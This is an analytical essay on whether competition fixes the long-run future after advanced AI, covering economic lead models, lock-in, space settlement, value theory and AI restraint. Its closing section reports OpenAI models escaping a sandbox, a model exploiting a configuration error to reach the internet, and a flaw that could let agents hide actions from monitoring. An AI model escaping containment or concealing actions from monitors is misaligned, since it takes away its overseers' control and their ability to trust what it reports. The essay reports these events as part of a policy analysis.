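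In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when each of these would happen. The model has two blocs, one of which starts between three months and two years ahead. It tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and the hardware needed to run it.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that, left to itself, the gap in quality shrinks at a rate a each year as the follower copies the leader's technology. The gap in use shrinks at a rate b. Two effects work against this. Using AI widely provides experience that makes it better, with strength β, and better AI gets used more widely, with strength ρ. The leader pulls further and further ahead if

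β × ρ > a × b

If a and b are both 0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are instead both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing. So the leader can win even without AI that directly speeds up AI research. If its AI speeds up research enough to outpace copying, a becomes negative and the gap always widens.

In the model, a hardware shortage that slows both sides can still protect the leader's advantage over the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, and earn more income.

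Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, choosing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. Between 20% and 24% were of the kind in which the lead fades, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

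These percentages are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The range for the model's technology feedback ran from −0.3, where copying is fast, to +0.5, where AI accelerates its own progress. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and any positive value guarantees a widening gap. When the value was negative, the lead faded in more than half of the simulations. The model is more useful for identifying what affects the outcome, which is mostly whether AI accelerates its own progress. It did so in 96% of the simulations with a 100-fold gap.

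Whether AI accelerates its own progress also affects whether the follower can stop the gap from growing. Sytsma tested a broad attempt to hold the leader back, including restrictions on its hardware, that began once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in about 12% of the cases with self-accelerating AI and 93% of the cases without it, although there were only about 80 cases without it.

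Being 100 times richer wouldn't necessarily let the leader rule the world. Sytsma says the model doesn't show that the leader could coerce anyone or that its position would be permanent. The model leaves out alliances and war, and a much poorer rival with nuclear weapons might still defend itself.

A rival might also find a different way to compete. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagined a country far behind on Earth that was the first to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites that collect a star's energy. If it succeeded, it would have so much energy that the leader's economy on Earth would hardly matter. The commenter acknowledged that some rare material might limit how fast anyone could build a swarm.

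### From ten years to forever

A government could secure its power forever in stages, even if it couldn't do so at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years. In that time, it develops the means to stay in power for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach.

Whether this works depends on how the government's risk of collapse changes over time. Suppose the risk is 10% in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. The government then has a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting ten million. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. In Tarsney's terms, a government like this would make the events that cancel an action's effects increasingly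 rare.

MacAskill thinks people in power will want to make early results permanent. Rulers have often purged their opponents and suppressed rival beliefs, and rulers who expected to live forever would have even more reason to. Having power later helps people protect whatever they value. They may even think it reckless not to lock anything in, because someone worse could take over.

Many rulers have also tried to secure their position and failed, so the evidence that rulers want to do this is much stronger than the evidence that they can. MacAskill's own estimate is fairly moderate. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

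### Dividing up the stars

Space settlement could make the results of early competition permanent even if nobody won outright. MacAskill reports that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If advanced AI leads to explosive growth, such settlement might become possible surprisingly soon.

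If star systems are much easier to hold than to capture, whoever gets one first can keep it indefinitely. Owners might sell some systems or give them away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first, so the rules for the first division would matter a great deal. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, most of the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour whoever was richest, and a more principled scheme could go wrong if its designers had the wrong principles.

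Defenders may have the advantage. An invading fleet would have to slow down as it approached, where the defenders could see it. It would arrive far from home and face opponents who could draw on the industry of a whole star system. But releasing a great deal of energy at a target is easier than building something that can survive it, and an attacker who only wanted to destroy wouldn't need to slow down.

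A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80%, but called the dynamics unclear and gave no calculation. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics but is struck by how often people tell him they are confident about it. Nobody has experienced war between stars, so the 80% is best read as one informed person's guess.

Defence dominance wouldn't stop the race for unclaimed stars. Suppose one group leaves ten years before its rival and travels at 99% of the speed of light, while the rival travels at 99.9%. The rival overtakes it after about 1,100 light years and reaches everything beyond that point first. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so most of it would go to the faster group. But if the first group travels at 99.999%, no rival could catch it within a million light years. Once ships travel close enough to the speed of light,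 a short head start matters more than any later increase in speed.

Agents that care only about growth, like Carlsmith's locusts, would be well suited to a race to settle space. Defence dominance would then protect whatever they had taken. Defence dominance helps good values only if people with those values are competitive when settlement begins, or if everyone agrees beforehand on how to divide the stars.

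The speed of light would also make distant settlements almost impossible to govern. A message to the other side of the galaxy could take tens of thousands of years, and so could the reply. Settlements that began with the same values might come to hold different ones, and competition between them could begin again.

AI-enforced institutions could reduce this drift, since every ship could carry a copy of the original AGI to check its settlement against. But with enough settlements, some would probably drift anyway. If there were a million, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Under defence dominance, that settlement would keep its own star system and couldn't take others, but its neighbours couldn't force it to return to the original laws. If attack were easier, they might be able to, but the settlement might also conquer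 them. So defence dominance would preserve the borders between settlements better than it would preserve a shared set of laws.

The expansion of the universe may eventually separate some rivals for good. Assadi cites Toby Ord's finding that in tens of billions of years, groups of galaxies will no longer be able to affect one another. But by then, competition would have had a very long time to determine who lived in each group.

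### Making the wrong values permanent

The more effective these mechanisms are, the more dangerous it would be to use them badly. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that a totalitarian world government could be unusually stable. Its leaders would have no free country to compare themselves with, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could even try to prevent all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination between states than a world government.

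MacAskill worries that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment. Moral progress also often comes from having to answer people who disagree, and a dictator would never have to listen to them. A dictator could still, in principle, think hard about ethics or give up power later.

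One possible safeguard is to make the procedure for changing values permanent but leave the values themselves open to change. A constitution could protect free argument, and AI-enforced treaties could expire after a fixed time. Someone would still have to decide what counts as free argument and who takes part, and those decisions could affect everything that came later. MacAskill also warns that committing to a few minimal moral rules could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

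Keeping many independent societies would also limit the damage. Suppose there are 100 equal societies, all secure against attack, and each has a 1% chance of becoming permanently cruel. On average, one of them will, and it will control 1% of the world's resources. A single world government with the same 1% chance would be equally bad on average, but the cruelty would cover either everything or nothing. With many societies, the others could offer to trade with the cruel one or argue with it. They couldn't rescue the people living there, because the defences that protected the good societies would protect the cruel one too.

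## Is the space of possible futures large in a way that helps?

Grace's image of a plateau among very different hills makes a better future sound easy to find, because there are so many to choose from. But the step from "many futures are possible" to "we can reach a better one" runs four claims together:

- People can imagine many futures.
- Civilisation could actually reach several of them from here.
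- The ones it could reach differ greatly in value.
- Choices made now affect which of them it reaches.

A wide range of ideas about life after advanced AI doesn't show that events could go in a very broad range of ways, according to Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought. Moorhouse was replying to a reader who had drawn that conclusion in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and compared it to being unsure who will win an election and concluding that every candidate will win and share power.

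Suppose a thousand futures are possible and a thousand paths lead out of the present. Of these paths, 999 lead to the same future, which is worth 10 points. The last path later forks into the other 999 futures, one of which is worth 100 points and the rest 5. A civilisation that picks its path at random will almost certainly end up with 10 points, however many futures the last path leads to. According to the argument from competition, many paths likewise lead to the same future.

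People who could recognise the last path might take it. But if they then chose blindly among its forks, they would average about 5.1 points, less than if they had stayed with the crowd. To gain from leaving the crowd, they need at least a 5% chance of finding the 100-point future, more than fifty times the chance they would have by choosing blindly. This is why MacAskill requires an action's long-run effect to be predictable as well as lasting.

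### How rare are the best futures?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the "best feasible future" as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as that, and a "eutopia" if it is at least 90% as good. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is worth the same as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

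By that standard, many futures might seem mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Few people would risk losing that future on a coin toss in which one of the outcomes is extinction.

They list ways such a world could still miss most of what was possible. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled billions of galaxies. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human values. It might pursue bliss when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the other way round. No choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and the inhabitants might never notice their mistake. Most people since the start of farming have lived in societies with some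 mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong.

Their simplest model treats the value of the future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1:

value = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

If a civilisation's value is the product of five factors, one that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, although its average score is 0.74. A civilisation that scores 0.6 on all five has a higher value, 0.078. Raising the first civilisation's weak factor from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its value, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 would add only 11%.

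If each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future's expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half that, or 0.32, and only about one future in 160 is.

This depends on the factors being independent. If one underlying cause, such as how well a society reasons about ethics, gave all five factors the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great, roughly twenty times as many as if they were independent. Steering would also be simpler, because there would be only one thing to improve.

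*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series the essay belongs to, objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. This is a serious gap because if one factor is negative, such as whether people are glad to be alive, a higher score for size makes the future worse. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely.

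The critique also suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Steering would then probably matter more than survival even if it were extremely hard. But the model gives a figure that small only when the average future is compared with a perfect score on every factor. With a hundred factors, the best feasible future would score only about 10⁻²⁹, and the average would be about a tenth of that. Nearly all of this average would come from the best 0.01% of futures, and a typical future would still be worth practically nothing by comparison.

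### What the theory of value changes

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that theory (less than 1%, say) when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" theory, a much wider range of futures is mostly great.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a great future has to be enormous. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all of them wouldn't be enough either, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than ordinary good ones. Some of their support for this comes from a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which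 is weak evidence about minds that nobody has designed yet.

Other theories put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, anything humans do adds very little, and its value again grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, a modest civilisation could get close to it, though the theory may still be fussy, depending on how it counts bad things.

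Suppose x star systems full of good lives are worth x / (1 + x), so that one system is worth 0.5 and a billion are worth just under the limit of 1. If a theory applies this formula to good and terrible systems separately and then subtracts, a civilisation with a billion good systems and one terrible one scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one with a billion good systems and ten terrible ones scores about 0.09. If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, ten terrible systems make almost no difference.

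The second method is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because it implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness and a single happy solar system is mostly great. They conclude that most plausible theories are fussy. A reader could reasonably make a similar objection to a theory of value on which a wonderful solar system is worth almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that theories on which value grows with resources can seem fanatical.

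The choice of theory also affects which future to aim for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table gives the expected value of each option, based on their illustrative figures, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

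| Theory of value | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good, and far worse bad outcomes | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right has to weigh the theories against one another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that plausible ways of doing this favour different options. So two people could agree that the future can be steered, and agree on what each choice would lead to, but still work against each other.

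### Would people agree on what to aim for?

A kind of future can be rare among the possible ones and still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for the ones that do. Flight also evolved in animals more than once, without anyone aiming for it.

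Competition can therefore produce very specific outcomes, provided that they help the competitors. Some things that help them, such as knowledge and feats of engineering, may also be good in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually stop when they have enough. Someone who buys books to read will end up with fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Competition might produce a fair amount of what is good, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it produced close to the most valuable mixture of good things.

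The remaining possibility is that people aim for good outcomes on purpose. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal, so agreeing on them doesn't mean people share the same goals. Once people have plenty of all three, those who value bliss and those who value getting what they want may design very different lives. Forethought compares this to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

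Past moral progress is weak evidence that diverging futures would later converge. It may have depended on accidents, or on economic conditions that advanced AI would end. Much of it came from mistreated people organising and protesting. Chickens can't organise or protest, and developers could design digital minds never to complain.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and let people think for the equivalent of millions of years. But people would still have to want the results. They might pick advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do today, or reject conclusions that seem alien to them. Great wealth might make people more generous, since most of them want only so much for themselves, but so far it has done little. Billionaires hold roughly $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion.

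People might fail to converge on the same values whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth might strike most people as very strange, and they might avoid learning it or learn it without changing how they act. If there aren't, it is hard to see what would lead different people to the same values. Even two people who cared only about pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently.

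A post listed under *Moral realism* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that values might converge in practice even without objective moral facts. Its "convergent morality thesis" is that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would reach approximately the same values if they reflected for long enough. Approximate agreement would be enough on an easygoing theory, but the remaining differences could still eliminate most of the value on a fussy one.

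### Trading towards a good future

Perhaps only some people need to have good aims for the future to go well. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued that agents with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In Forethought's example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

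Groups can also share the same resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each would get half of its ideal by dividing the universe equally. Both would gain if they could instead build a society 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible. Two groups that worship rival gods would gain less from sharing, because no temple would satisfy both. Forethought expects this problem among groups that each want as many resources as possible for one very particular purpose.

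The good that the trade does then depends on how much the people with the right aims already own. Forethought roughly guesses that if they are one in a thousand of the whole population, they might be one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. They also have to keep what they own until the bargaining starts, because trade can't help people whom competition has already left with nothing. Forethought counts an evolutionary future among the obstacles to a great one.

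Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. Suppose that, per unit of resources, carrying out threats does 100 times as much harm as other uses could do good. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh the good from the other 99%. People with good aims might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they had.

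In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He moved closer to 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then came down slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after examining them in more depth. These estimates are a personal judgement, but they imply that even if only a narrow range of futures is very good, that alone doesn't justify despair.

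### Do small differences in values matter that much?

Much of this pessimism relies on what AI researchers call value fragility, the idea that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one shapes with great power and precision will be worth little to the other. Many people who worry about AI more or less assume this, so they think an AI with almost the right goals would be about as bad as one with the wrong goals.

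Carlsmith isn't sure that this is true, and would like someone to work out when it holds. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, but its goal is very different from what humans value. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty and helpfulness would be a fairer test. It might behave much as people wanted in ordinary circumstances, and it isn't clear how hard it would have to optimise for its values before the difference became serious.

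Some values are also easy to satisfy. An agent that only wants there to be at least one paperclip would be satisfied with almost any future. Even agents that want much more could give some weight to what others want. If an agent that controlled a billion galaxies left one of them to people who wanted only a common-sense utopia, those people would get almost everything they cared about. That would not satisfy someone who wanted every galaxy used in the best possible way, so Carlsmith's doubts are strongest for easygoing theories.

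One reader of Carlsmith's essay drew attention to a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose an AI scores every possible future within ε points of the score that humans would give it. The AI picks the future it scores highest. At worst, it has overrated that future by ε and underrated the humans' favourite by ε, so the loss is at most

2ε

If the AI's scores for possible futures never differ from human scores by more than five points out of 100, humans lose at most ten points when the AI chooses. Disaster requires the AI to be badly wrong about at least some futures. That can easily happen if its values match human values in familiar situations but differ in new ones. So for steering the future, how an AI's values extend to new circumstances may matter more than small errors in the values it shows today.

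Carlsmith has some sympathy for the common intuition that a world with many powers would be less fragile than a world with one, but can't find a convincing reason for it. If a universe full of paperclips is worthless, dividing it among agents that want paperclips, staples and drawing pins doesn't obviously help. Having more agents helps if one of them happens to share your values, or if living alongside one another makes them value each other's independence.

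### Near zero on the scale

Comparing every future with the best one can also make very good futures sound worthless. Moorhouse himself calls this a "missing mood" in the discussion thread. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one could still be far better than the world today, with more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has had so far.

Suppose the present world is worth a billionth of the best feasible future and a common-sense utopia is worth a ten-thousandth. Both are worth close to zero compared with the best future, but the utopia is 100,000 times better than the present. Measuring value against the present instead of the best future doesn't change which gambles are best under a theory of value, so it doesn't answer Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument. It does show that even if the future will probably achieve less than 10% of its potential, it could still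 be far better than the present.

### A bigger prize and a smaller target

When the futures within reach are more varied, the best of them is likely to be better, so there is more to gain by reaching it, but it is also easier to miss. Suppose one future in 1,024 is worth 100 points, the others are worth 10, and reaching the good one takes ten correct yes-or-no decisions. People who decide by tossing coins can expect about 10.1 points. People who get each decision right 90% of the time have a 35% chance of reaching the good future and can expect about 41 points.

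If there are about a million futures and still only one good one, reaching it takes 20 correct decisions. The same people then have a 12% chance of success and can expect 21 points. Making the space a thousand times larger therefore cuts their chance by only about two-thirds, as long as their judgement stays equally good.

If competition settles five of the ten decisions with no regard for value, the chance of getting all ten right falls below 2%. The expected score drops to about 11.7, hardly better than tossing a coin for all ten, if a single mistake ruins everything. If each correct decision instead adds nine points to a starting score of 10, people who control only five decisions can expect 73 points, compared with 55 if all ten were left to chance. Partial control is therefore worth a great deal only if the good features of a future add up, rather than all being needed at once.

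If good futures are a small target, people could also be tempted to seize power because they think nobody else's values will be close enough to their own. Forethought advises most people against this. If values never converge, one person can still expect to gain only a tiny share of control. If humans, AI systems and even aliens would tend to reach similar moral views under good conditions, the future could be worth far more, and a person can probably do more good by helping create those conditions.

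Another reader in the discussion thread doubted whether aiming for the best future made sense. Forethought itself thinks people will probably miss it, so the reader suggested they might do better to improve the society they have and settle for one that is very good and hard to upset. The two aims can conflict, because, as the reader noted, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, the nearest improvement sometimes takes a society further from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that nobody has to take whatever gamble gives the best chance of a great future, especially if it means centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He hopes the two approaches will lead to similar choices in practice, since concentrating power looks bad under both.

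## If the destination cannot be steered, is building AI the only choice that matters?

Suppose competition decides where civilisation ends up, so that no choice about the design or ownership of advanced AI makes a lasting difference. The decision whether to build it at all might still seem to matter. Step 4 of the argument from competition is that this decision changes the destination, and step 5 is that no other decision does.

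### Could people refuse to build AI but be unable to steer it?

Step 4 is hard to reconcile with the earlier steps, because pressure strong enough to undo every treaty, constitution and design choice should also undo a decision not to build AI. If the whole world can resist that pressure and refuse to build AI, it may also be able to agree on what sort of AI to build.

Steps 4 and 5 could still both be true if competition is weak now and becomes strong only after advanced AI arrives. Rich societies can tolerate many handicaps now, and a difference of one percentage point in growth takes centuries to matter. Among digital minds that copy themselves, a takeover might take only a decade. In that case, people could still refuse to build advanced AI, but they would have no influence after building it. A ban might also be simpler to write and check than rules for building AI well.

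The ban would have to last, though. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. The risk also grows with the number of countries able to build AI. If ten countries each have a 0.1% chance of building it in any year, the combined risk is about 1%, and if cheaper technology raises the number of countries to 100, it is nearly 10%. A single defector could be enough to defeat the ban if AI let its economy outgrow all the others.

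People who could enforce a ban on AI for a million years would have ended the competition that makes steering seem hopeless. They could also use that power to allow some kinds of AI and forbid others, or to lift the ban once they knew how to build AI well. So even a completely successful ban would leave people with other choices that affect the destination.

### The case for inevitability

Technological determinists avoid the inconsistency by giving up step 4. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They think AI that can replace human workers will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

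Much of their evidence comes from inventions that people made twice. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design. Language models seem to fit the pattern. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

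The founders also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities on a grid, money, the number zero, kings, tax officials and standing armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it.

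Finally, they list failed attempts to hold back technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government's restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. They think nuclear power is an exception because countries lose little by giving it up when coal and gas do the same job.

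The double inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult would still have made it cheap. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so the case is weak evidence about what would have happened if both governments had forbidden the work. A list of things that were invented twice also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

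The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is better evidence, because the two societies developed separately, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the founders draw. By the founders' own account, 10,000 years of similar problems gave the two societies similar tools and offices but left them with different languages, traditions and gods. Someone could accept that advanced AI is coming and still think that the long-run future depends on who builds it and what they believe. The essay supports the view that building AI isn't a choice, which counts against step 4. It gives much weaker support to step 2, that the same winners emerge whatever the starting conditions.

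### Wheels and solar panels

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to the essay section by section. The title refers to the doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth who would be saved. Drago has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI that answers to individual users.

Drago starts with the wheel, which the Mechanize essay lists among the inventions that separate civilisations all arrived at. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they lacked animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. A society can therefore have a useful idea and leave it unused for centuries.

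A determinist could point out that Mexico did eventually get wheeled vehicles. Drago calls this argument unfalsifiable because, with unlimited time, any missing technology can count as one that hasn't arrived yet. That is a fair objection to the word "eventually". But the wheel reached Mexico with an invading army, which is how such gaps close according to the argument from competition. The example also shows why the date and source of a technology can matter. The people who got carts in the sixteenth century were subjects of Spain, and their history might have been very different if they had built their own a few centuries earlier.

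Drago also notices that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on. The claim is at first that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, and later that only those offering a quick and overwhelming advantage are unstoppable. If people judge whether an advantage was overwhelming by whether anyone held back, nothing could count against the claim. This problem weakens the historical evidence more than it weakens the prediction about AI, because anyone asked in advance to name technologies with an overwhelming advantage would probably put advanced AI near the top.

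His main positive example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar power when it couldn't compete with coal, manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply, and now it can compete. The Mechanize founders could say that this fits their rule, since people can give up a technology when a good substitute exists. But the substitute exists because people set out to create it. Competition doesn't work against this kind of steering, because once the cleaner technology is cheap, using it puts nobody at a disadvantage.

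Drago wants the same for AI, with tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. He argued partly that such tools were more useful than autonomous agents, which were still clumsy in 2025. That argument is much weaker now, because by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finding unknown flaws in the company's own defences. Tools that need a human also have to keep up with agents that improve every few months, whereas solar was catching up with a coal industry that had stopped improving much. Drago accepts that he can't guarantee success.

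His argument about engineers is stronger. So few people can advance the frontier of AI that, according to press reports, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. If talent is that scarce, researchers who refuse to work on something can delay it. Their influence may not last, because the leading companies are trying to automate AI research. Another critic of the essay argues that humanity could become better at making decisions together, and so gain control it has never had over technology. A reader answered that this might take centuries, while AI might take decades.

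### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Strep A bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year, but US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against them from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, although it might make them more competitive, and when someone in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Development can also stall without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while hundreds of thousands of Americans died of bacterial illness every year.

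Governments have also held back weapons. They abandoned most of the 30-odd nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Such cases are probably more common than they seem, because historians write more about the weapons that armies used than about those that nobody built.

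The relevance of past cases of restraint to AI depends on whether the people who held back lost ground to people who didn't. A country without a strep vaccine doesn't risk conquest by one that has it. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. The Tokugawa shoguns kept firearms out of general use in Japan for about 250 years, but Japan had little contact with foreign powers for most of that time, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about cloning, which would take decades to give a country any advantage and became feasible only about a generation ago.

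Nuclear weapons are a harder case. The Mechanize founders treat them as proof that countries won't give up a power they can't get any other way. Yet most countries that considered building them didn't, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Restraint kept the number of owners down to nine and the weapons out of use, but it didn't stop them from being built. Nine nuclear powers can leave the rest of the world more or less as it was. If advanced AI lets its first owner outgrow everybody else, the same degree of restraint wouldn't prevent that, although it could still affect who the first owner is.

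AI also lacks some of the features that made restraint easier in the past. Restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned any money, and when a single institution controlled the research. AI companies sell each new model, and several of them are competing.

On the other hand, building the most advanced AI takes rare equipment and a great deal of money. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments measure the computing power that companies use and put hard caps on it. He thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips. He wants to stop only systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and he would allow even those once people know how to make them safe and decide together to go ahead. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, writes that in effect two companies in one city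 are advancing the frontier, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He says that only the United States and China are in the AI race, whereas even North Korea could build a nuclear bomb.

These are good reasons to think that governments could restrain AI now, but they may not hold for long. As methods improve, AI that costs billions to build today may be affordable for a small country in 20 years. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that maintaining a ban for several decades would be hard. Many actors could break it, a new government could withdraw from it, and research on better algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre.

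### What developers did in 2026

By the middle of 2026, many of the people building AI wanted a way to slow down. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is good evidence that the pressure is real, since the signers work under it. It also shows that many of them would welcome an agreement.

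OpenAI did slow down after its systems misbehaved. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

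Anthropic went further by holding back without an accident forcing it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September, when he, the leaders of OpenAI and others made commitments. Experts assessed these in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so the delay risked disappointing new investors. But smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time,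 and Amodei said that voluntary measures weren't enough and that the rules should be law.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. Even if every American company had stopped for six weeks and no Chinese company had slowed, America's lead would have shrunk by less than a quarter. The Chinese companies would probably have slowed a little too, because they learn from American models. Without that help, ChinaTalk estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. A two-year pause, however, would be longer than even that larger gap.

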